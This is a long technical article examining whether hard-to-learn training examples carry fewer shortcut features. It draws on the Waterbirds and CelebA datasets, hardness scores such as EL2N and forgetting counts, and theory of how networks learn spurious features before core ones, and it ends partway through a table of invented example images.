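# Hardness as a proxy for spuriosity: do hard-to-learn training examples carry fewer shortcut features?

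## What the assumption says and how its two sides are measured

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign new pictures to classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, usually trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the network's weights until its average loss over the training set is small. The loss on an example is higher when the network gives less probability to the right label. ERM does not favour the properties of a picture that a person would use. If the cows in the training pictures nearly always stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal itself does.

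According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the network then tends to learn a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. For example, it misclassifies a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

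A property like the grass is a shortcut feature, or spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The cow is a core feature. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists three in use. Under these definitions, a feature is a shortcut if it fails on data from a new distribution, if it has no causal tie to the label, or if adversarial changes to the input easily break it. The grass example fits the causal definition most directly.

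Training examples usually aren't labeled with the shortcuts they contain, which makes shortcuts much harder to deal with. Many methods for training robust classifiers therefore single out the examples that are hard for a network to fit, assuming that these contain no shortcut. Hardness can be measured during training with almost no extra computation, so it matters a great deal whether this assumption is true.

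### Waterbirds and three other datasets

The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each class appears on its usual background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the counts:

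| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly. Those 4,555 are bias-aligned examples, whose shortcut feature points to the correct label. The other 240 are bias-conflicting examples, whose background points to the wrong bird.

Each cell of the table is a group, and an image's group label records its class and shortcut feature. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, and it can be far below the average. For example, a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM on Waterbirds reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group.

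Three other datasets come up repeatedly in this literature.

- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities' faces, 162,770 of them for training. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond, and the shortcut feature is gender, because 94% of the blond people are women.
- UrbanCars, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, shows city cars and country cars with two shortcut features, the background and an object beside the car, each of which matches the label in 95% of training images.
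- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; negation words such as "never" go with contradiction.

ERM leaves a similar gap on CelebA (94.8% on average, 41.1% on the worst group) and a smaller one on MultiNLI (82.5% and 65.7%).

### Five claims under one name

Somebody who says that hard examples carry fewer shortcut features may mean any of the following.

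- (a) A network fits bias-aligned examples sooner, on average, than other examples.
- (b) A hard example is probably not bias-aligned.
- (c) An example that is not bias-aligned is probably hard.
- (d) Sorting examples by hardness sorts them by spuriosity, the degree to which shortcut features that agree with the label are present.
- (e) Training on the hard examples yields a less biased model.

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes (d) outright and calls it Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry. Other authors often slip from one claim to the next, which is a problem because (a) doesn't imply the rest.

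Claim (a) can hold when (b) does not. If a network finds half of the 240 bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds hard, and only a tenth of the 4,555 bias-aligned ones, (a) holds comfortably. But the hard images then include 120 bias-conflicting images and about 456 bias-aligned ones, so roughly four out of five show birds in front of their usual background. Bias-conflicting examples are rare almost by definition, since a feature that often misled would be a poor shortcut, and rarity alone can outweigh a large difference in averages.

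The same thing happens with a real network. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM early on Waterbirds, the model classified 86.2% of the training images correctly but only 7.1% of those in its worst group, a gap that strongly supports (a). The 13.8% it got wrong is about 660 images. The training set has only 240 bias-conflicting images, so at least 420 of the errors were on bias-aligned ones.

Claim (c) fails for a different reason. If a network finds 20% of bias-conflicting examples hard and 10% of the others, the averages differ in the right direction, but four in five bias-conflicting examples are still easy. The result also depends on when difficulty is measured. With standard settings and training to the end, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image in every Waterbirds group correctly. No bias-conflicting image was therefore hard by final training error,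 yet the network misclassified 40% of test images in its worst group. It had fitted the bias-conflicting training images without learning a rule that covered new ones. If hardness is used to detect bias-conflicting examples, (b) concerns precision (how many of the flagged examples are bias-conflicting) and (c) concerns recall (how many of the bias-conflicting examples are flagged), and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

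For (d) to hold, the whole ranking must be correct, including the order among the 95% of images that are bias-aligned. Spuriosity varies among these images too, since one duck may sit on an open lake and another in front of a strip of pond. But their hardness could just as well depend on the bird's size, its pose, or a wrong label. A ranking could put all 240 bias-conflicting images at the hard end, and so satisfy (a), (b) and (c) with a suitable cut-off, while ordering the other 4,555 in a way unrelated to the background.

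Claim (e) is about a second model, trained on the examples the first one found hard, and even perfect detection of bias-conflicting examples would not guarantee it. If the hard examples in Waterbirds were exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images, every waterbird in that set would be on land and every landbird on water. The background would then predict the label perfectly, with the original association reversed, so a network trained on those images alone would have a stronger shortcut available than before.

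The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on coresets, subsets that replace the full training set. On CelebA, training on the hardest 40% of the data, by one common score, gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 58.9% for a random 40% and 79.0% for the easiest 40%. The order was reversed on Waterbirds, so whether training on hard examples helps can depend on the dataset.

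### Absent, misleading and unused shortcuts

"Carries fewer shortcut features" is an imprecise description of a landbird on water. That image has a background cue like every other image in the set, but the cue points to the wrong class. An image with no usable background, such as a bird against plain grey, need not be equally hard, because the network would have to classify it from the core feature alone, whereas for the landbird on water the core feature has to outweigh evidence for the wrong class.

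Li and colleagues offer a rare example of both cases with one shortcut. They noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have a watermark across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A standard network (ResNet-50) scored 48% on those validation pictures, against 76% over all classes. Adding a watermark to them raised the score by 40 percentage points. Adding the same watermark to the whole validation set, where it is misleading for nearly every class, cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

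Formal definitions can blur the distinction between a missing cue and a misleading one. Kappiyath and colleagues define the spuriosity of an example as the fraction of the dataset's spurious attributes that it contains. If this is taken literally, land and water are both spurious attributes and every Waterbirds image contains exactly one of them, so every image has the same spuriosity. The measure separates these images only if it counts just the attributes that agree with the example's own label, so that a landbird on land scores one and a landbird on water scores zero. An example with no cue would then also score zero, the same as one with a misleading cue.

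When a dataset has more than one shortcut, a single example can be bias-aligned for one and bias-conflicting for another. The two cues in UrbanCars are independent given the class, so 90.25% of the training images have both the usual background and the usual object, 4.75% have only the usual background, 4.75% have only the usual object, and 0.25% have neither. A city car in an alley with a cow beside it is bias-aligned by its background and bias-conflicting by its object. Whether such an image counts as hard depends on which cue the network uses.

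The last distinction is between the presence of a feature in the data and a model's dependence on it. Geirhos and colleagues separate the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the decision rule a network learns, and illustrate the difference with a toy task. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The position cue was equally present for a convolutional network, but its design, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

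Measuring a network's dependence on a cue requires an intervention. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a cue as evidence only if removing it from the image lowers the network's score for the class it had predicted by more than a set threshold; the predicted class need not change. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests a trained model on either a garment against a blank, average-coloured background or the shortcut without the garment. The model's accuracy on each indicates how well it can classify from that evidence alone. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures a whole network's dependence as a single number, the rise in its error on clean test data when it is trained on skewed data instead of clean data.

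The assumption relates spuriosity, which is the presence of shortcut features in an example, to hardness, which depends on how a particular network behaves. The two are connected through the network's dependence on those features. If a network doesn't use backgrounds, a landbird on water is no harder for it than the same bird on land, and its hard examples will carry no information about backgrounds, however skewed the dataset is. Finding no shortcut among one network's hard examples therefore doesn't show that another network trained on the same data won't rely on one.

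### Measuring hardness

Hardness is how slowly or how poorly a given model fits a training example, and researchers measure it in many ways. The simplest measure is the loss at a chosen point in training, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced EL2N, short for error L2-norm. It is the length of the difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the true label is (1, 0), a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) differs from it by (−0.1, 0.1), which has length √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. A prediction of (0.2, 0.8) differs by (−0.8, 0.8), which has length √(0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.13. The formal definition takes the expected value of this length over the randomness of training, which Paul and colleagues estimated by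 averaging the scores of ten networks a few epochs (passes through the data) into training.

With two classes, EL2N is √2 times the probability assigned to the wrong class, so it ranks examples in the same order as the same network's loss. With more classes, the rankings can differ. If the correct class gets 0.2 and a single wrong class gets the remaining 0.8, EL2N is 1.13. If eight wrong classes get 0.1 each, EL2N drops to about 0.85, while the loss is 1.61 in both cases. EL2N is therefore higher when the network concentrates its error on one wrong class, as one would expect it to do when misled by a cue.

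Prediction entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ over the classes k, measures how undecided the network is and does not depend on the label. It is 0.33 for the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and 0.50 for (0.2, 0.8). A network that relies on the background and is 90% sure that a landbird on water is a waterbird would give that image the same entropy as an easy landbird in a forest, although the loss on it is 2.30 and its EL2N is 1.27. Entropy can therefore miss the examples one is looking for when a shortcut makes the network confident in the wrong class.

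Two other scores track an example through training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events, the times the network goes from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. Each example is checked only when it comes up in training, so the count is a lower bound. An example that the network never gets right has no forgetting events, so the paper adds a rule that treats it as forgotten infinitely often. Without that rule, bias-conflicting examples of this kind would rank among the easiest.

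Cumulative loss is the sum of an example's loss over all epochs. Averaging the losses instead gives the same ranking if every example has the same number of measurements. Unlike the final loss, cumulative loss distinguishes an example the network learned in the first epoch from one it learned in the fiftieth, even if both losses end near zero.

The remaining scores don't use the classifier under study. Instead, a pretrained network converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the score is the embedding's distance from some centre. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) finds the centres with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters, and measures an example's difficulty by its cosine distance to the nearest centre. A variant uses the centre of the example's own class. Both measure how untypical an example is in the pretrained network's embeddings,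 which is related to, but not the same as, how hard it would be for a classifier.

| Score | Uses the example's label | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes | The network and the moment of measurement |
| EL2N | Yes | The network and the moment; usually an average over runs |
| Prediction entropy | No | The network and the moment |
| Forgetting count | Yes | The whole training run |
| Cumulative loss | Yes | The whole training run |
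| Distance to nearest cluster centre | No | The pretrained embedding and the clustering |
| Distance to class centre | Yes | The pretrained embedding |

No entry in the last column is "the example alone", and the sources disagree somewhat about how much that matters. Paul and colleagues concluded that the EL2N ranking is a property of the dataset, because scores from one network worked well for pruning the training data of another. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* that changing the architecture shifted the difficulty of many individual examples by more than chance. The two results are compatible because pruning only needs most of the ranking to be right, while a method for detecting whether a particular image conflicts with a shortcut depends on that image's score.

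Individual scores are also noisy. Kwok and colleagues trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared average scores between batches of five runs. From one batch to another, a typical example's rank shifted by 3–10% of the dataset's size, and 5–20% of examples switched between the easy and hard halves. Scores varied more for hard examples than for easy ones, which makes selecting hard examples less reliable.

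There are many hardness scores, but the choice among them may matter less than it seems. Kwok and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores they analysed. Most of these scores came from the course of training, and none measured distance to cluster or class centres. The result is evidence that loss, EL2N and forgetting largely agree on which examples are hard, but it does not show whether this shared measure of hardness is related to shortcuts.

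### Measuring spuriosity without hardness

Testing the assumption requires a measure of spuriosity that is not derived from hardness. A ranking like that of Kappiyath and colleagues, which infers spuriosity from the order in which a network learns its examples, cannot be used because it would agree with hardness by construction.

Studies usually measure spuriosity with group labels. In Waterbirds and UrbanCars these labels are exact, because the dataset makers chose each background. In CelebA they come from annotations of the faces, and in MultiNLI they come from a search for a short list of negation words. Group labels cover only the shortcut that somebody thought of. They are also coarse, since a label can record that the background is water but not how much of it is visible.

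Classifying the labeled groups as "aligned" or "conflicting" takes another step, which is less straightforward than it looks. Dharmasiri and colleagues compare how common a shortcut feature is within a class with how common it is overall, using the ratio B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a) for class y and feature a. A group is bias-aligned if the ratio is above 1 and bias-conflicting if it is below 1. For waterbirds on water, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.26, or about 3.7, and the definition sorts the four Waterbirds groups as expected.

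In CelebA, women make up 58% of the training faces and 52% of the non-blond ones, so the ratio for non-blond women is 0.89 and they count as bias-conflicting, even though they are the largest group in the dataset, with 71,629 faces. Together with the 1,387 blond men, they bring the bias-conflicting share to 45%. But three quarters of the women in CelebA are not blond, so a guess based on gender alone would still get the non-blond women right and the blond men wrong. The blond men are therefore likely to be hard, but there is little reason to expect the non-blond women to be. Any test of (b) or (c) on CelebA that pools the two groups will mostly measure the non-blond women.

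*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes a finer measure, the spuriosity ranking, which needs no list of shortcuts in advance. The method starts from a network trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input, because people can interpret such a network's internal features more easily. For each ImageNet class, it selects the five features in the last layer before the output that contribute most to the network's score for that class. Human reviewers then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly, with heatmaps of the responsible regions, and decide whether the feature responds to the object (core) or to something that merely accompanies it (spurious). The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".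 The reviewers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be spurious, spread over 357 classes.

The spuriosity of an image is the average activation of its class's spurious features, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation within the class:

spuriosity(x) = (1 / |S|) · Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here the sum is over the features i in S, the set of spurious features for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation. Otters in water score highest in their class, and otters on land score lowest. A low score on ImageNet therefore means that the usual cue is absent, but not necessarily that a misleading one is present. On Waterbirds, every image has either a land or a water background, so the lowest-ranked waterbirds are on land, where the usual cue is absent and the background is misleading.

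The formula uses neither loss nor error, so comparing its output with hardness is not circular. It still depends on a network, because only features that the network learned and used heavily can enter the ranking. For 643 of the 1,000 classes, the reviewers found no spurious feature among the five. When applied to hair colour in CelebA, the method found a dependence on skin colour, which the standard group labels omit.

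Moayeri and colleagues used the rankings to compute a spurious gap, which is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Across 89 models, accuracy was between 10 and 30% lower where the cues were absent. Retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. This is roughly the result expected under (e), but they chose the examples by measured spuriosity, not by hardness.

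In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning models did worse when the shortcut feature was present. This usually happened because a feature that accompanies one class also defines another. For example, the body of a car accompanies the class "car wheel" but also defines the car classes, so models often labeled such images as some type of car. Accuracy was 54.2% lower on average on car-wheel images with the strongest cues than on those with the weakest.

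## When a shortcut makes an example easier to learn

Hardness can reveal a shortcut only if the network uses it and learns it before the core feature. We can generally expect that order because networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Large areas of blue or green are probably easier to learn than the shape of a bird, so a network trained on Waterbirds should first fit the images whose background predicts the right class.

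This argument needs the shortcut to be simpler than the core feature, which isn't true of every shortcut.

### Harmful and benign shortcuts

"Learning from Failure" (2020), which introduced an algorithm of the same name for training less biased networks, found that a bias in the data does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. In one experiment, each class of object usually appeared with a particular type of image corruption, such as snow or fog, which served as the shortcut. As the corruption increased over four levels of severity, an ordinary network's accuracy on images that broke this pattern fell from 44% to 14%. More severe corruption is easier to see but also obscures the object, so the experiment made the shortcut easier to learn and the core feature harder to learn at the same time.

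*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as harmful for a given model if breaking its link with the label would make the label harder for that model to predict, and as benign otherwise. The paper measures difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of the network, a simple classifier gives the example the class of its nearest neighbours in that layer's internal representation. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this class no longer changes.

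To test the distinction, they stacked pairs of small images. The lower image determined the label, and the upper image was a shortcut that matched the label in every training example. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and tested it with the upper image blanked out. With two classes, a network that had learned only the shortcut would score about 50%.

| Core feature (mean depth) | Shortcut (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
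|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

The network largely ignored a perfect shortcut whenever the shortcut was harder to learn than the core feature. It relied on the shortcut when the shortcut was easier, although that result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 20 points). The training data contained no bias-conflicting examples, so the experiment shows which feature a network relies on but not which examples are hard for it to learn.

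A shortcut that is benign in this sense is less important to find, but it can still harm another network, as the position cue can in the task with stars and moons.

Prediction depth is a hardness score that, like prediction entropy, doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. A landbird on a water background therefore counts as easy if the early layers already classify it as a waterbird and the later layers do too.

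### The first steps of training

A network with a single output, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird", shows how an easy shortcut separates the two groups. At the start of training the output is close to zero, so each class gets a probability of about one half and the loss on every image is about log 2, or 0.69. Each image pulls the output towards its own label with a force equal to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong class, so at first all images pull about equally hard.

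All 4,795 training images pull the weights that respond to the bird towards the correct rule. The 4,555 bias-aligned images pull the weights that respond to the background one way, and the 240 bias-conflicting images pull them the other way. The net pull on the background weights is still 90% of what it would be if all the images were bias-aligned. If the network responds much more strongly to backgrounds than to birds, it will learn the background first.

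Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when this happens in a simplified model. Let α be the bias-aligned share of the data, and let βₛ and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The strength of a feature is the amount by which a training step on one example changes the output on another example through that feature. The margin of an example is the output multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the network is right. At the start of training, the margins change at these rates:

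- bias-aligned examples: ½ [β_c + βₛ(2α − 1)]
- bias-conflicting examples: ½ [β_c − βₛ(2α − 1)]

The factor 2α − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share. The second rate is negative, and the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises, if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c.

Fazla and Hashemi proved that under this condition there is an initial period in which the loss is below log 2 for every bias-aligned example and above log 2 for every bias-conflicting one. (This is the loss at the average margin over random starting weights.) If the shortcut has strength 2 and the core feature has strength 1, the condition is 2(2α − 1) > 1, so α must exceed 0.75.

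| Bias-aligned share α | Initial change in margin, aligned | Initial change in margin, conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.60 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.75 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +1.4 | −0.4 |

At α = 0.60 the condition fails, but the network still learns aligned examples more than twice as fast as bias-conflicting ones. The condition therefore shows when bias-conflicting examples start to get worse, not when they become harder than aligned ones. In this model they are harder on average as soon as α exceeds one half. The condition also can't hold unless the shortcut is stronger than the core feature, however common the shortcut is, because 2α − 1 never exceeds 1.

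The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, which describes extremely wide networks. The kernel is a table of how much a training step on each example changes the output on every other example, and in this regime it stays fixed throughout training. The data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions carry the signal. Here there are only two such directions, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and separate parts of the network process them. The theorem doesn't give the length of the initial period. Fazla and Hashemi also treat the two strengths as unknown, so nobody can check the condition on a real dataset before training.

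They tested this prediction on a toy dataset. Each input consisted of two numbers, β_c times the label and βₛ times the shortcut attribute. They trained a linear model on many combinations of α and βₛ/β_c, and report that the highest loss among bias-conflicting examples changed as predicted when the combination crossed the boundary.

The match is not exact, however. In the toy data, the β values are input sizes, and the kernel multiplies inputs together, so the strengths in the theorem's sense are β². A short calculation shows that the conflicting loss first rises when βₛ²(2α − 1) > β_c². For inputs of size 2 and 1, the boundary is at α = 0.625 instead of 0.75. The toy check supports a trade-off between strength and frequency, but not the precise formula if strength means input size.

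Some evidence also comes from a real network. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole image, the bird alone or the background alone. The output settled much earlier in training for the background alone than for the bird alone.

### How the remaining errors teach the core feature

The shortcut can't keep reducing the loss for long. As the margins of bias-aligned examples grow, these examples contribute less to the gradient, while the misclassified examples contribute more. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates that a network using only the shortcut minimises its loss by giving the class favoured by the shortcut a probability of α.

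With α = 0.95, the loss is then 0.05 on a bias-aligned example and 3.0 on a bias-conflicting one, so hardness separates the groups very well. The gradients on the shortcut now cancel, because 95% of the examples contribute 0.05 each in one direction and 5% contribute 0.95 each in the other. For the core feature, every example's gradient has the same direction, so the average is 0.095, and half of it comes from the bias-conflicting 5%.

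At the start of training that sum was 0.5. The core feature therefore still improves, but at only 19% of the speed it would have without the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues derived the general factor, 4α(1 − α), which is about 4% at α = 0.99. As the network learns the core feature, the loss on bias-conflicting examples falls again and hardness separates the groups less well.

The network may keep the shortcut at that point. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks trained with a high α kept it even after learning the core feature, with the two features mostly in separate sets of neurons. With α around 0.6, the shortcut gradually faded.

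### A proof without a fixed kernel

Unlike real networks, a network in the NTK regime doesn't develop new internal features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids this limitation for one problem. Each input is a string of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, which is exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small share of examples, and the network can use it directly. The remaining entries are noise.

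LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with fresh examples at every step, learns the shortcut first. In a very short opening phase, the weights on the third entry take the same sign as the neurons' output weights, and then they grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature also grow by a constant factor per step, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is roughly √d times larger, and the predictions soon depend on the third entry alone.

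In the final phase, which takes up most of training, the bias-aligned examples have such large margins that the shortcut grows more slowly and XOR learning almost stops. By the end, accuracy is close to 100% on bias-aligned inputs and close to 0% on bias-conflicting ones. By then, the network has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The opening phases occur for any fixed share of bias-conflicting examples below one half. The proof for the last phase assumes that this share shrinks towards zero as d grows. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough fixed share, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

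LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a single idealised neuron whose shortcut had already reached its equilibrium. Its XOR weight grows at a rate of 2α(1 − α) log(α / (1 − α)). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are bias-conflicting (α = 0.95) and 0.09 when 1% are (α = 0.99), so the core feature emerges about three times more slowly at 1%.

This matters for any method that uses a partly trained network's errors as signs of a misleading shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that such a method must not stop training before the opening phases end, because the network's errors may not yet have much to do with the shortcut. If the share of bias-conflicting examples is not tiny, the method can also stop training too late, after the network has learned the core feature.

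### The majority class as another shortcut

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also used the kernel, but to study which patterns a network learns fastest. They split the network's output into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the dataset that the network learns independently of one another. With a squared-error loss, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the network has removed 98% of the error along the first by the time it has removed 63% along the second.

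Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and clustered data, a pattern has a large eigenvalue if it points towards clusters that contain much of the data and lie far from the origin. When the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each contributes its share of the data times its squared distance from the origin. This multiplies frequency by strength, as Fazla and Hashemi's condition does.

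Common clusters also keep more influence after training converges if the data within each cluster vary. For two clusters at distance 1 that hold 45% and 5% of the data, the paper's formula gives weights of 0.47 and 0.09 in the final output when the variance is 0.5. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. A shortcut can therefore still affect predictions on new images after the network has stopped improving.

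The evidence is weaker on real images. Lim and colleagues measured how closely a labelling of the training images matched the kernel's leading patterns, and called this its availability. In both Waterbirds and CelebA, a shortcut label was more available than the true label. But they had constructed the shortcut labels by hand from the network's test predictions. For Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water, so it differed from the true label on 56 of the 4,795 training images. Each measurement used a random sample of 500 images, which would contain about six of these.

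A second Waterbirds experiment is more informative because its results did not follow the expected order. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from random weights instead of weights pretrained on other images. They also tested a label based purely on the background. The network learned this label more slowly at first than the true label, and the background label's availability was consistently lower. Yet the network's final test predictions were closer to the background label than to the true label.

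Lim and colleagues traced this to the class sizes. The network began by predicting "landbird" for every image, so the majority class acted as another shortcut. The standard Waterbirds counts fit that explanation. Always predicting "landbird" agrees with the background label on 74% of the training images, with the true label on 77%, and with "waterbird only if on water" on 78%. The network learned the label with the highest agreement first and the one with the lowest agreement last.

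A hardness score taken during this stage would be misleading because it would count landbirds on water, which are bias-conflicting, as easy and waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned, as hard. Giving both classes equal total weight in the loss should reduce the problem.

Fazla and Hashemi extended their condition to several shortcuts. Each shortcut contributes a term β(2α − 1), which speeds up learning of an example if the shortcut agrees with its label and slows it down otherwise. In CelebA, 45% of the training faces are bias-conflicting, so 2α − 1 is only about 0.10 for gender. Gender would need nearly ten times the strength of hair colour to raise any example's loss by itself. But the majority class also acts as a shortcut, and because about 85% of the faces are not blond, its 2α − 1 is about 0.70. Blond men conflict with both shortcuts and non-blond women conflict only with gender,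 the weaker one, which fits the earlier expectation that only the blond men are hard. Blond women agree with the gender shortcut but conflict with the majority class, so they may be hard early on despite being bias-aligned.

The same sum shows how a strong shortcut can hide a weak one. Suppose that in UrbanCars the core feature has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object beside the car 0.8. If an image has the usual background and an unusual object, its margin initially changes by ½(1 + 1.8 − 0.72) = +1.04, so its loss falls quickly. Such images make up 95% of those with an unusual object, so a method that looked only for rising losses would miss nearly all the images that conflict with the object shortcut.

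The order of learning also depends on the network's starting weights. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in data where 95% of the cats, but only 5% of the dogs, were dark. With random starting weights, the network relied on colour. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available than the colour label throughout, and the network relied mainly on the animals. A shortcut that makes examples easy for a new network may have much less effect on a pretrained one.

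### When both features develop together

The accounts above mostly describe a network that first learns the shortcut, then makes errors on the exceptions, and then learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues used artificial data, in which they could set the complexity of both features, to test how general this sequence is.

The first type of feature was a parity, the product of a fixed set of entries that are each +1 or −1. Parities are hard to learn because only some of the entries give no information about the product. The difficulty rises exponentially with the number of entries in the product. The second type was a staircase, the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each term helps the network learn the next, so long staircases are much easier to learn than long parities.

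In one parity experiment, the core feature used ten entries, the shortcut used four, and α was 0.9. The network learned the shortcut quickly and the core feature much later. The theory of Qiu and colleagues explains this gap. The initial pull on the shortcut again contains the factor 2α − 1, but the pull on a parity also shrinks by a factor of roughly √n with each additional entry, where n is the length of the input. Having six fewer entries makes the pull on the shortcut stronger by a factor of about n³, so the network would learn the shortcut first even if the correlation were weak.

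With staircases of seven and fourteen entries, the network learned the two features at the same time, so its early errors did not reliably identify the bias-conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues applied two published methods for finding such examples and evaluated them by the Jaccard score, which divides the number of correctly flagged examples by the number that are flagged, bias-conflicting or both. The methods worked well on parities, but the best score stayed below 0.5 on staircases and on a set of domino images with more difficult features. If a method flags as many examples as there are bias-conflicting ones, a score of 0.5 means that a third of its flags are wrong. Giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

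Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks make these methods look better than they are, because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features. This is a serious concern for new datasets, where the difference in complexity is usually unknown. Their experiments also make harmful and benign shortcuts harder to distinguish. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of the core feature, and with limited data this delay made the final network less robust.

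Their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even with α at 0.99, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy on bias-conflicting examples goes to zero. The results are compatible because the proof covers a limited number of training steps and an α that approaches 1.

### Differences within a group

In the basic theorem of Fazla and Hashemi, all examples within a group, bias-aligned or bias-conflicting, have the same loss. Hardness then separates the two groups perfectly for a while, but only because the theoretical model leaves out all other differences between examples. For the same reason, the model can't show which of two images of ducks on water has the more prominent background.

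An extension in the same paper gives each example its own core strength and shortcut strength. The initial change in an example's margin is then half the weighted sum of these two strengths, with the shortcut term subtracted instead of added if the shortcut conflicts with the label. The weights depend on the whole dataset. The invented cases below use a weight of 1 for the core feature and 1.25 for the shortcut.

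| Image | Core strength | Shortcut strength | Initial change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible duck, strip of pond | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.25 |
| Half-hidden duck, open lake | 0.4 | 1.6 | +1.20 |
| Clearly visible landbird, strip of pond | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| Blurred duck, barely visible water | 0.15 | 0.2 | +0.20 |
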